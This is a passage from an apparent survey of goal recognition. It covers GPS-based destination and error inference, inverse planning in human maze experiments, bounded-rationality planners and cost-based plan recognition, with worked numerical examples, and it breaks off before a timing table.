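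The model has separate probabilities for each trip segment, one for each turn at each junction, since someone riding the bus to work and someone driving to the grocery shop may turn different ways at the same corner.

Liao and colleagues point out that goals and trip segments correspond to two levels of policies in an AHMM. The policy for a goal selects a trip segment, and the policy for that segment selects turns until the person reaches the segment's end. They therefore reused Bui's algorithm for the upper levels, with Rao-Blackwellisation as before, and added a Kalman filter for the person's position along the street.

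Unlike the AHMM's top-level policy, a goal in this model ends when the person reaches it, and the model then draws the next one. But as in the AHMM, the goal can't change before then.

The model also has a counter for waiting. A person who reaches a bus stop has started the bus segment but may wait there for several minutes, so the model draws a random waiting time, up to a maximum. Liao and colleagues found this far more robust than allowing a change of transport at every time step. The kitchen model described earlier addressed a similar problem, with time spent at the stove.

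### Learning goals from long stays

Nobody labelled the training records. The learning began with a flat model, which has no goals or trip segments, from earlier work by Patterson, Liao and colleagues, in *Inferring High-Level Behavior from Low-Level Sensors* (2003). The computer then worked in four steps:

1. It used expectation maximisation with the flat model to estimate how long the person had stayed on each street and how likely they were to change transport there.
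2. It grouped neighbouring streets where the person had stayed, and treated a place as a goal if the person had spent more than an hour there in total.
3. It treated a street as a bus stop if the probability of changing from foot to bus there was at least 0.85, and found car parks in the same way.
4. It added these places to the upper layers and ran expectation maximisation again. This gave the probabilities of moving from one goal to the next, of choosing each trip segment given the goal, and of making each turn given the trip segment.

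The method found the person's six most common destinations (home, work, a grocery shop and three friends' houses) and all the bus stops and car parks they often used.

The researchers added those names to the map afterwards. In the model, a goal is a place where the person has spent time. Spending time somewhere is usually good evidence that the person meant to go there, but an hour of delays at the same bus stop would meet the definition just as an hour at a friend's house would.

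Learning goals in this way still removes a major limitation of the camera systems, whose modellers had to think of every destination in advance. However, the model can recognise a trip to a place only after the person's records include a stay there.

### How early the model predicted the destination

Liao and colleagues compared their model with an earlier one by Ashbrook and Starner, which predicts the next goal from the current goal and the one before it. That model ignores the GPS readings between goals, so its prediction stays the same throughout the trip. The table gives the proportion of test trips for which each model predicted the right goal.

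| Share of the trip completed | Model that ignores movement | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Routine alone accounts for much of this accuracy. The person's last two goals were enough to predict the next one more than two times in three, and observing the first quarter of the trip improved on that by only six percentage points. The largest gain came between halfway and three quarters of the way, when the hierarchical model's error rate fell from 18 per cent to 2 per cent. By then, many alternative destinations may have been behind the person or on other roads. The hierarchical model started slightly behind because it used only the current goal to predict the next one.

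According to a footnote in the 2004 paper, the researchers left out trips to new goals. The figures therefore measure how well the model predicted destinations it had already learned, and would have been lower if the test had included those trips. Neither version gives the number of trips, so it is hard to say how much the percentages would vary in another month.

On one trip from home to work, the hierarchical model soon gave the workplace a high probability, while the estimate from the flat model, which lacks the upper layers, was meaningless until the person had nearly arrived. Because the flat model has no variable for the goal, finding the probability of reaching the workplace would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible routes there. That takes too much computation for a distant goal, so the researchers used only the most likely route.

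They also tested how many blocks ahead each model could correctly predict the person's route and transport. In half of cases, the flat model was right for 5 blocks and the hierarchical model for 43. If errors were equally likely at every block, the flat model would be right about 87 per cent of the time at each block and the hierarchical model about 98.4 per cent. A modest improvement at each block therefore makes a large difference over a whole journey. The hierarchical model does better because it follows the turns for one goal at a time.

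### Detecting a departure from routine

In 2004, Liao and colleagues considered detecting trips outside the routine by adding an "unknown goal" to the list of goals. The particle filter would then need a huge number of samples, because any place could be a goal or a point where the person changes transport.

They instead ran the hierarchical model, trained on the person's habits, alongside an untrained flat model that included the streets, bus stops and physical limits on travel but no habits. At a junction, the trained model might give the usual turn a probability of 0.9, while the untrained model might give it 0.3. If the person makes that turn, the odds in favor of the trained model triple. If the person makes a turn to which the trained model gave 0.01 and the untrained model gave 0.3, the odds in favor of the untrained model rise thirtyfold.

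In one test, the person drove to work as usual, and the trained model soon had the higher probability. In another, the person took the usual bus home but stayed on past the usual stop. The trained model's probability rose while the bus followed the familiar route, then dropped quickly after the missed stop.

The novelty layer in the 2007 version makes the same comparison. Each sample in the particle filter follows either the trained or the untrained model and has a small probability of switching between them, so the filter can also detect when the person returns to a familiar route.

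A high probability of novelty means that general knowledge of streets and buses now predicts the person's movements better than their habits do. The person may have fallen asleep on the bus or be going to a new restaurant two stops further.

### The wrong bus

Liao and colleagues tested the difference between a mistake and an ordinary trip using a trip in which a person meant to go home but took a bus towards a friend's house. The training data included both that bus route and the one home. The researchers analysed the trip twice, once with the goal fixed at home, as if the person had entered it into the system, and once with the model inferring the goal.

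For the first 700 seconds, the two bus routes were the same, and both analyses gave a high probability to normal behaviour. The bus then made a turn that the person had never taken on the way home. The probability of an error jumped when the goal was fixed at home, but the trip still looked normal when the goal was left open, because the bus was on a familiar route to another familiar place.

A constructed example shows how one turn can produce such different results. Suppose that just before the turn, the odds are 10 to 1 that the person is following a learned routine. People going home make this turn with probability 0.01, people going to the friend's house make it with probability 0.9, and the untrained model assigns it a probability of 0.3.

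If the goal is fixed at home, the odds of novel behaviour to routine become 1 × 0.3 to 10 × 0.01, or 3 to 1, which makes the probability of novel behaviour 75 per cent. A second turn with the same probabilities would raise it to 99 per cent.

If the goal is open, suppose that home has a probability of 0.6 before the turn and the friend's house has 0.4. The trained model then gives the turn a probability of

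0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.366.

This is higher than the untrained model's 0.3, so the odds in favour of a learned routine rise from 10:1 to about 12:1. If the commuter is following a learned routine, the friend's house now has a probability of 98 per cent.

The open analysis is reasonable given only the GPS record, which points to a visit to the friend, and it is correct about where the bus is going. To call the trip a mistake, the observer also needs to know where the person meant to go. In this test, that information came from the person, not the trajectory.

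Fixing the goal creates the opposite problem. Suppose the person had entered "home" and then decided on the bus to visit the friend. The GPS record could be identical, and the system would report an error just as confidently, because it can't represent a change of purpose during the trip and the fixed goal rules out the friend's house.

The researchers found the same pattern in a walking test, in which the person left the office and walked away from their usual parking place. With no destination specified, the probability the model assigned to normal behaviour stayed fairly steady, because the route was consistent with many earlier walks from the office. When the destination was specified, that probability fell after about 125 seconds, once the person began to turn away from the car park.

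### How likely a person is to make mistakes

The system calculates the probability of an error as

Pr(error) = Pr(novel) × Pr(error | novel).

The GPS record determines the first factor, and Liao and colleagues set the second by hand. They suggest a value of zero for someone who seldom makes mistakes and a much higher value for someone with a cognitive disability. If the destination is known, they set the second factor close to 1, since a person who takes a new route to a familiar place has probably made a mistake.

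Suppose the probability of novel behaviour is 0.9. The probability of an error is then zero if the second factor is zero, 0.3 if it is one third, and 0.72 if it is 0.8. Three people on the same bus with identical GPS records could have these three different error probabilities.

For the tests with an open goal, the researchers set the prior ratio of typical behaviour, error and deliberate novelty at 3:1:2. Under these priors, one third of novel behaviour is error, so the calculated probability of an error can't exceed one third, however strange the trip becomes. When they fixed the goal, they set the probability of deliberate novelty to zero, which removed this ceiling. The priors therefore explain part of the difference between the two analyses, although in the bus test the main reason was that the friend's house could explain the trip.

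Learning the second factor from data would require records of which unusual trips were mistakes, and the researchers left this for later work. A carer might be able to give a reasonable estimate, but nobody could do so for a stranger recorded by a street camera.

Their phone application, Opportunity Knocks, solved much of the problem by asking the user. It showed pictures of the most likely destinations, and the user chose one and then a route. This moves some way from keyhole recognition towards intended recognition, because the user supplies information for the system to use.

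In one trial, a user who had carried the device for a month told the application they were going home by bus, but boarded a bus to a friend's house. The application raised an alert only when the probability of an error passed 80 per cent. After the bus left the expected route, the phone made a knocking sound. The user got off and selected home again, and the application used live bus information to direct them to another bus. If the user hadn't entered a destination, the application would have had no good reason to interrupt a ride to the friend's house.

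### Fixed thresholds and a single subject

Liao and colleagues say the main limitation of their system is its use of fixed thresholds to find goals and changes of transport. A parent may stop only briefly at a school, so a high threshold would miss the school, while a low one would count places where the person waited at traffic lights as goals.

The one-hour threshold could lead to both mistakes at once. Suppose that on each of 22 days in the month, a parent spends two minutes at the school and three minutes at a slow traffic light. The school's total is 44 minutes and the traffic light's is 66, so only the traffic light would count as a goal.

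The researchers responded with a model that finds and labels places together. In *Extracting Places and Activities from GPS Traces Using Hierarchical Conditional Random Fields*, Liao, Fox and Kautz used the wider context of a person's activities to decide which places were significant, so they could consider what the person was probably doing there as well as how long they stayed. But Liao and colleagues note that these later models were not designed to predict a person's goal or detect errors.

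All the accuracy figures come from one person with six main destinations. A courier, or a student with irregular hours, might be much harder to predict. The model also didn't use the time of day or the day of the week, and Liao and colleagues expected that including them would greatly improve its predictions. A person leaving home at eight on a Monday is probably not going to the same place as at eight on a Saturday.

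### Destination prediction in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems use large neural networks and far more data, but they often work on a different problem. *TransGTE* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) predicted the destinations of taxi trips in four cities from the first part of each route. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual destinations.

| Share of the trip completed | Porto | Chengdu | Shenzhen | San Francisco |
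|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,761 | 1,959 | 3,975 | 2,402 |
| 50% | 868 | 1,002 | 1,882 | 1,358 |
| 90% | 218 | 212 | 563 | 543 |

Halfway through a trip, the system can therefore identify a part of the city but usually not a street. It unsurprisingly does less well than a model choosing among one person's six regular destinations, because taxi passengers could be going almost anywhere and the system doesn't use a record of each passenger's habits. Removing information about time made little difference, increasing the error in Porto from 1,761 to 1,789 metres at the start of the trip, though time might matter more for a commuter.

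Qin and colleagues' system assigns a probability to each square on a map, then predicts a single point by averaging the squares' locations, weighted by those probabilities. If the passenger is equally likely to be going to an airport or a railway station, that point may lie in a suburb between them. The probabilities would be more useful for inferring the passenger's goal.

Recent improvements in accuracy have often been small. Qin and colleagues reduced the error by 3 to 6 per cent on average compared with the best earlier system in each city. *TraveL* (He, Fu and Lee, 2026) reports an improvement of about 4 per cent from a model that also learns how travel times vary among drivers. *TrajMamba* (2025) reports much larger gains, but on an easier task. It leaves out only the last five points of each trip, so the vehicle may already be close to its destination. The review *Machine Learning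 in Micromobility* (2025) warns that results from different prediction tasks are not directly comparable.

Other researchers now use language models to predict a person's next stop from their past stops, as Ashbrook and Starner did without them. In *Towards Efficient and Evidence-grounded Mobility Prediction with LLM-Driven Agents*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to select which parts of a person's history to look up when the routine was unclear. The system's first choice was correct 71 per cent of the time on phone data from Tokyo. But people in that dataset stayed in the same area at 71 per cent of steps, so always predicting that they would stay might have done about as well. On two datasets in which people moved more often, the accuracy was 33 and 34 per cent. In one of these tests, on 200 people in Shanghai, the system got 67 right and the best conventionally trained network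 got 44. Language models may therefore be particularly useful when there is little history to train on.

In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) used a week of phone records from Shenzhen residents and asked GPT-5 to rank 100 candidates for each person's next stop after 2 p.m. The model ranked the correct place first 5.6 per cent of the time without records from earlier days, and 18.5 per cent of the time with six days of them. Adding age, gender, occupation and income did not detectably improve its accuracy, although giving it another person's details made it less accurate.

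This agrees with the earlier GPS study about the value of a person's own habits, but about 46 per cent of the next stops were places the person had not visited earlier in the records. Although a longer history would no doubt have included some of these places, leaving out new destinations, as Liao and colleagues did, may still exclude a large share of what people do.

The choice of candidate goals also affected measured accuracy more than six days of personal history did. Removing the distances from the prompt raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points when the wrong answers were places near the person, but lowered it by 22.3 points when they were popular places from across the city.

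Some companies have evidence that comes closer to a stated intention than GPS records do. *IntTravel* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 90 days of logs from 163 million users of Amap, a Chinese navigation service. The logs include searches, purchases and requests for directions. Someone who looks up a restaurant and asks for a route has revealed much of what an observer of the journey would have to infer. The system ranked the correct next destination first 66 per cent of the time, against up to 64 alternatives. It also predicted the mode of transport with 68 per cent accuracy, and suggested places where the user might stop on the way to a known destination.

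Methods for detecting unusual trips remain difficult to evaluate. *BeSTAD* (2025) calls finding deviations from individuals' own habits in large populations a significant challenge. *IBAD* (2026) had no real labels for abnormal days, so its tests replaced some of a person's days with someone else's, or with days from a different part of the same person's week. These tests show whether a system can recognise a day that doesn't fit the person's routine, but not whether it would recognise a mistake, since the replacement days were probably ordinary for the people who lived them.

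## People judging where a figure in a maze is going

The recognisers described so far need either records of earlier journeys or a modeller to write the policies. Human observers often manage without either. Someone who sees a stranger hurry across an unfamiliar station can usually guess which platform the stranger wants, perhaps by working out how a sensible person would get to each. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model and compared it with people's judgements about a figure moving through a maze.

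Inverse planning means inferring a goal by working out which goal would have led a roughly rational planner to act as observed. From early in life, people seem to expect efficient movement. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants aged 6 to 12 months saw a simple shape take an efficient route to a goal and expected it to keep taking efficient routes after the surroundings changed.

### From a goal to the probability of a step

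In the maze, the figure could stay where it was or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall blocked the way. Staying still or moving straight cost 1 and moving diagonally cost √2, until the figure reached its goal. For each possible goal g, the computer solves a Markov decision process with these costs. The solution gives the value Q_g(s, a), which is minus the expected cost of taking action a in square s and then carrying on to g. A shorter route therefore has a value closer to zero.

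A perfectly rational figure would always take the action with the highest value. Baker and colleagues assumed instead that better actions are exponentially more probable:

Pr(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_g(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that square. This is the Boltzmann choice rule, also known as softmax. The rationality parameter β determines how reliably the figure takes the better action. If β is zero, the figure moves at random, and as β rises it keeps more and more closely to the shortest route. When one action leads to a route two steps shorter than another, the figure prefers it by 2.7 to 1 if β is 0.5 and by 55 to 1 if β is 2.

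Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the likelihood of the whole path under each goal. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the prior probabilities of the goals to give the probability of each goal given the path. Suppose that goals A and B are equally likely and a wall with a gap in it stands in the way. The figure needs 9 steps to reach A and 12 to reach B if it goes round the wall, or 11 to reach A and 8 to reach B if it goes through the gap. The observer sees the figure go round. The table treats the path as a single choice between two routes.

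| β | Probability of going round if the goal is A | Probability of going round if the goal is B | Probability of A after the figure goes round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.0003 | over 99.9% |

The same detour can be weak evidence of the figure's goal or near proof of it, depending on how rational the observer assumes the figure to be (β). If the gap is closed, the detour is the only route to either goal, so the probability that the figure is heading for A stays at 50 per cent whatever the value of β.

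### Noise, a change of mind or an errand

Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs back the other way. She may still be heading for the same place but moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next stop. The researchers built a version of the model for each explanation.

The first version, M1, gives the figure one fixed goal, so it treats any detour as noise. In M2, the goal can change after any action, with probability γ. M3 allows one subgoal, which can be any square in the maze, on the way to the final goal. The researchers also tested a simple heuristic, H, which picks the goal that the figure has just moved towards and ignores the rest of the path. H is equivalent to M2 with γ set to 1, because earlier steps are irrelevant when the goal can change freely at every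 step.

The AHMM resembles M1 in that its top-level policy lasts for the whole walk. Its lower levels play a similar role to M3's subgoal.

### The maze experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. The maze had three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The researchers told participants that each animation showed an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. There were 99 different animations.

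Participants' ratings fit the reasoning in the constructed example. While the figure went round a solid wall, they gave A and B similar ratings. When the wall had a gap and the figure still went round, they rated B much lower, because a figure heading for B would have gone through the gap.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and then rated which goal the figure "had in mind" at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people watched complete paths to a single marked goal. They then judged whether the same figure, starting from a new place, would take a direct path or one that passed through a possible subgoal.

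The table gives the correlation between each model and the average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| | Goal during the walk | Goal at an earlier moment | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
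| Latest movement only (H) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as M2 in the first experiment because all the models gave similar results for most paths. They differed mainly just after the figure had passed a wall with a gap, when its latest steps were equally consistent with heading to A or B. Participants who had seen it go round the wall still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic gave the two about equal probability. If the next step led clearly towards B, participants switched to B at once. M1 still gave A the higher probability because its estimate had to fit all the earlier steps as well. Only M2 matched the participants both before and after the turn.

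M1 and M3 could hardly have succeeded in the second experiment, because they assign one final goal to the whole path. They therefore produced the same answer for every moment on it, whereas participants' answers varied. That variation is good evidence that people can think of a walker as having changed their mind. But asking what a figure had in mind at a particular moment may itself suggest that its goal changed, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased participants. The best-fitting value of γ was 0.65, compared with 0.25 in the first experiment.

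The third experiment distinguished a change of mind from an errand, or subgoal. Participants were more likely to infer a subgoal when the detour was longer and when paths from different starting places bent at the same square. They did not infer one when the path bent to get around a wall. M3 reproduced all of these judgments. M1 always predicted the direct path, and M2 treated each detour as a change of mind, so it had no basis for predicting the same detour again. An observer may therefore be unsure whether a single detour was a change of mind or an errand, but seeing the same detour several times makes an errand much more likely.

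No version matched the participants best in every experiment, and the researchers fitted the parameters separately for each one, with β ranging from 0.5 to 5 for the best model. They suggest that people choose among the versions according to the paths they have seen. In support of this, they found that in all three experiments, the version that gave the full set of paths the highest probability also matched the participants best.

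These correlations measure agreement with human judges, not accuracy. The researchers designed the paths, so there was no real walker whose goal participants could get right or wrong. The task was also simpler than watching a person in an office, because participants knew all the possible goals and knew that the figure was pursuing one of them.

### Policies derived from goals

Baker and colleagues contrast inverse planning with the AHMM and with Liao and colleagues' GPS model, neither of which derives the probability of an action from the goal. In inverse planning, the computer calculates that probability from the goal, the map and the costs. If a building gets a vending machine, the modeller adds its location to the list of goals and the computer works out how people would walk to it. If someone locks a door, the computer recalculates the routes in the same way.

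In the AHMM, "leave by the east exit" is only a label for a table of probabilities, whereas inverse planning calculates those probabilities from the exit's location. A high probability for the east exit in inverse planning therefore means that the person's steps would make sense for somebody trying to get there, which is closer to a claim about intent.

In exchange, the observer has to assume that the person is roughly rational and to know what the person prefers to avoid. An AHMM can record an employee's habitual detour past the coffee machine, but M1 can only explain it by lowering β, which weakens the evidence from every other step. M1 also needed a lower β in the first maze experiment, where it fitted best with β at 0.5 and M2 with β at 2. M3 could treat the coffee machine as a subgoal, but this would be wrong if the employee merely liked the corridor.

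### Agents that plan badly

People also fail in ways that random noise describes poorly. For example, someone who locks the door after leaving their keys inside has followed a plan with something missing. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, object that the Boltzmann rule doesn't account for how difficult planning is. Under this rule, an agent sometimes picks a poor action but has an accurate value for every action, as if it had already solved the whole problem. An observer using the rule must also solve the whole problem for every goal, which is impractical in all but simple settings.

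Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced this agent with one that plans a little way ahead, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. Each round of planning examines a limited number of states, drawn at random and averaging 38 in their main tests. The search favours promising states. It scores each state s by

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g),

where c is the cost of getting to the state and h is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The probability of examining a state falls exponentially as f rises. The exponential rule therefore applies to the agent's search, and the agent then carries out whatever plan the search has produced.

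They tested the idea in a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door. The rough distance estimate ignores doors, so an agent that wants the blue gem may use its only key on the first of two doors to get closer, then be unable to open the second.

The observer infers the goal with a particle filter in which each sample contains a goal and a partial plan. It extends a sample's plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or does something the plan did not allow for, so it never has to solve the whole maze in advance. The full version can also restore a goal that resampling has eliminated if the agent later moves close to it, which a plain particle filter for the AHMM could not do.

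In the example with two doors, the program identified the blue gem as the goal even though the agent could no longer reach it. The Boltzmann observer gave the red gem the highest probability. Its estimates then stopped changing because, with no route left to any gem, further steps gave it no new information.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge the agent's goal every six steps on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The limited planner's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. On one path, the agent walked back to fetch a key it had passed earlier. Both people and the limited planner soon switched to the gem that required this key. The Boltzmann model continued to favour another gem, because it treats an agent randomly undoing its own steps as fairly likely. Eight people is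 a very small sample, but the gap between the models is large.

Unlike the maze ratings, the other tests included paths that people made towards a known goal. Five people produced 30 paths each. Three quarters of the way along a path, the program's first choice was correct 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze, which had three possible goals, and 73 per cent of the time in a puzzle about stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Guessing would have been correct 33 and 20 per cent of the time, respectively.

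In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) followed this up with more judges, 18 for the gem maze and 27 for the blocks. They added two further kinds of mistake to the limited planner. Its agent could take an action it had not planned, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as stacking "paer" for "pear". The model's inferences had correlations of 0.87 and 0.86 with human judgements. When the blocks spelled "paer", people already thought the goal was "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

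On maze paths that contained only slips, the simpler models matched people's judgments slightly more closely than the more elaborate model did. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans, probably because the agent needed to undo only one or two moves. Limited planning seems to matter most when a mistake lasts a long time or can't be undone.

A model of mistakes would not help with the commuter on the wrong bus, whose ride looked like an ordinary trip to a friend's house. Such a model can recover the intended goal only if that goal, combined with a plausible mistake, fits the path better than any other goal does without a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also limited the agent to a short list of final goals, with no hierarchy among them, and suggested grammars of goals and plans as a next step.

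### Pauses and easy goals

More recently, researchers have looked at evidence beyond the path. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a security guard who sees someone on camera approach a locked door. If the person stops there for a long time, the guard may infer that they want to enter the room, but if they walk straight past, they are probably going to the lounge.

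The researchers used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze, to study how people infer goals from movement. They recruited 100 people and analysed the answers of 95. Participants first tried to solve puzzles themselves, some of which were impossible, and then judged which of two goals another player was pursuing.

Before seeing any moves, participants already favoured the easier goal. Zhang and colleagues captured this with a simple prior. A goal's difficulty is 5 plus the number of moves in its shortest solution, with the number of moves capped at 26, and an impossible goal counts as 26 moves away. The prior probability of goal A is then

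Pr(A) = difficulty of B / (difficulty of A + difficulty of B).

If A takes 5 moves and B takes 15, their difficulties are 10 and 20, and A's prior probability is two thirds. These priors correlated with the participants' answers at 0.91.

An informative move quickly outweighed participants' prior beliefs. In puzzles where one goal was possible and the other was not, participants initially gave the possible goal an average probability of 0.56. This rose to 0.81 after a move towards it and fell to 0.24 after a move towards the impossible goal, which suggests that people will attribute an impossible goal to someone who appears to be pursuing it.

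Pauses had a smaller effect. In one set of puzzles, the probability of the easy goal rose from 0.69 to 0.86 when the player moved after a short pause, but only to 0.75 after a long one, perhaps because a long pause suggested a harder problem. In another set, the length of the pause made almost no difference. Adding timing to the best model did not improve its overall fit, so the guard's inference at the locked door may be less typical than it seems.

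Zhang and colleagues also found that likelihoods from a planner with limited lookahead matched the judges much better than those from a planner that finds optimal solutions, and at least as well as those taken from the participants' own attempts at the puzzles. This supports the case for limited planning with a far larger group than the eight people in 2020.

The judges were probably right not to expect optimal behaviour. In *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024), people played 15 navigation games on a grid of only 6 by 6 squares, and their routes still differed significantly from the shortest ones. An observer may predict such people better by learning their habits from data than by assuming a high β.

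### Agents with bodies

All these agents are points on a grid. Shah, Saeed and colleagues argue in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) that this leaves out much of what people use to interpret movement. A person walking may take the same route to a landmark as a point-like agent, but a person in a wheelchair may not. An observer who knew this would not treat a wheelchair user's detour round a staircase as evidence that the person isn't going to a room at the top.

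Their model simulates a simplified body and the physics of nearby objects. It keeps the rule that a plan becomes exponentially less probable as the energy needed to carry it out increases. In one experiment, 60 people saw someone begin to rearrange a set of blocks and judged which of two structures that person meant to build, or saw the finished structure and judged which action had come first. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.88. It outperformed a version without physics, simple measures of distance and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0, though the comparison with ChatGPT doesn't show how well newer language models would do.

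Shah and colleagues also tested the model on movement from place to place, using 22 obstacle courses made of platforms. Participants rated courses with wooden platforms as harder on average than matching ones with stone platforms, presumably because the lighter wooden platforms could topple. The model produced the same pattern, and its difficulty estimates had an overall correlation of 0.91 with participants' ratings. But participants knew where the agent was going and judged only how difficult it would be to get there, so the evidence that a simulated body helps explain goal inference comes from the test with blocks.

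## Route costs on a map, and agents that hide their destination

The inverse planners in the maze experiments need a value for every action in every state under every goal, which is impractical in large problems. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed that an observer can infer goals from the costs of just two plans per goal. On a map, the cost of a plan is usually the length of a route, so a route planner can compute it.

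### Two plans for each goal

In the first version of the method, from Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), the observer keeps only the goals for which at least one optimal plan includes the observed actions in the right order. A planning program works out the plans from a description of the possible actions, so nobody has to write a library of policies.

Under this test, a single wasted step can eliminate the true goal. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) give the example of an agent that wanders a little on its way to goal E, one of six possible goals on an 11-by-11 grid. Its path doesn't fit an optimal route to any of the six, so the strict version rejects them all.

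The 2010 method gives each goal a probability instead. For a goal G and observations O, the planner finds c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations, and c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood depends on the difference between them:

Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

Pr(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

This is the exponential choice rule from the maze experiments, applied to two whole plans instead of single steps. If the two plans cost the same, the likelihood is one half. If the plan that avoids the observed actions costs more, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors. For the wandering agent, the most likely goals are A, B and C up to step 3, C and D after step 7, and E alone after step 11.

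An ordinary planner can't take observations into account, so Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the planning problem. The marker switches on only when the agent has performed the observed actions in order. The planner solves the problem twice for each goal, once requiring the marker to be on at the end and once requiring it to be off. The observer can miss some actions, because the plan only has to contain the ones observed.

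One of their six sets of tests used only movement. The observer saw a student's changes of location on a campus and had to infer which of two activities the student was pursuing. With 10 per cent of the actions visible, the true activity was at least tied for most likely in 93 per cent of problems, but the two activities tied in a third of them. With 30 per cent visible, the true activity was always at least tied for most likely. A program had generated the movements.

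Computing time was a bigger difficulty. In a puzzle where the agent stacks blocks to spell one of 20 words, an exact planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per problem. A planner that accepts the first plan it finds took under a minute. But with half the actions visible, it ranked the right word first only 54 per cent of the time, while the exact planner always did.

Several errands at once are easier to recognise with this approach than with the AHMM. "Report printed and letter posted" can be a single goal, and the planner computes how to combine the two. The observer still has to list the combination as a candidate goal. Unlike the AHMM, the method also assumes that actions never fail and that the observer knows the exact initial state.

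### A walk across an open grid

A constructed example shows how to turn route costs into goal probabilities. A person starts at (0, 0) on an open grid and moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west. Goal A is at (8, 0), due east, and goal B is at (8, 6). The two goals are equally likely at the start. After six steps, the person is at (4, 2).

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps already taken | 6 | 6 |
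| Steps still needed | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 14 |
| Shortest route from the start | 8 | 14 |
| Wasted steps | 4 | 0 |

If the observer weights each goal by exp(−wasted steps), A gets 0.018 and B gets 1, so B has a probability of 0.98. If the observer thinks people waste steps more readily and uses exp(−wasted steps / 4), the probability of B is only 0.73. The observer can't determine from the map which weighting to use. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives B a probability of 0.97 with β at 1 and 0.65 with β at 1/4. These figures are a little lower because a person bound for B could have avoided (4, 2) without taking extra steps, so the formula gives B a likelihood of only one half.

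If the person instead walks eight steps due east, this wastes no steps for either goal, so the simple weights leave A and B at 50 per cent each. The straight line is the only shortest route to A, and any other route takes at least ten steps, so Δ is −2 for A. For B, Δ is zero. With β at 1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula therefore gives A a probability of 64 per cent.

They defend this by pointing out that A predicts the eastward walk better than B does, but the size of the preference is somewhat arbitrary. There are 3,003 shortest routes to B, and only one begins with eight steps east. If people bound for B chose among these routes at random, the walk would make A almost certain. If they chose only between the two routes with a single turn, A would have a probability of 67 per cent. The formula gives 64 per cent in both cases, because it uses only the cost of the lowest-cost plan of each kind,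 not the number of other plans. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that this is an approximation, reasonable when the best plan is much more likely than the rest, but that is often not the case on an open floor.

### When the current position is enough

Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina asked how much of this calculation an observer of movement needs in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017). They first simplified it by replacing c(G, not O) with the cost of the shortest route from the start. The difference is then the number of wasted steps, as in the table above.

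They prove that this gives the same result as the original formula unless every shortest route to some goal passes through the observed positions. Even then, the goals keep the same order if the observed path wastes steps for all the other goals. The two formulas disagree about eight steps east because that path fails both conditions. It lies on the only shortest route to A and also begins a shortest route to B.

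The second simplification discards the path. The person has taken the same number of steps whichever goal is the true one, so those steps cancel out when the observer compares goals. For each goal, the observer needs only

(shortest distance from the current position) − (shortest distance from the start),

and the goal with the lowest result is the most likely. At (4, 2), this gives 6 − 8 = −2 for A and 8 − 14 = −6 for B, so B is again ahead by four steps.

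The starting point matters as much as the current position. Someone who reached (4, 2) from (4, 6) has wasted no steps if they are going to A and eight if they are going to B, so the same square is now evidence for A. The observer must also know the map, the movement costs and the possible goals. Masters and Sardina assume equal priors over those goals.

Only the order of the goals is certain to stay the same. With plain exponential weights, B still has a probability of 0.98 at (4, 2). But in Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β at 1, the negative numbers push both likelihoods close to 1, and the probability of B drops from 0.97 to 0.53. Masters and Sardina fix most of this by adding a large constant to every result.

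They timed the three formulas on game maps and layouts of connected rooms, using paths slightly longer than the shortest. The table gives the average seconds per problem when the observer saw half the positions on the path.

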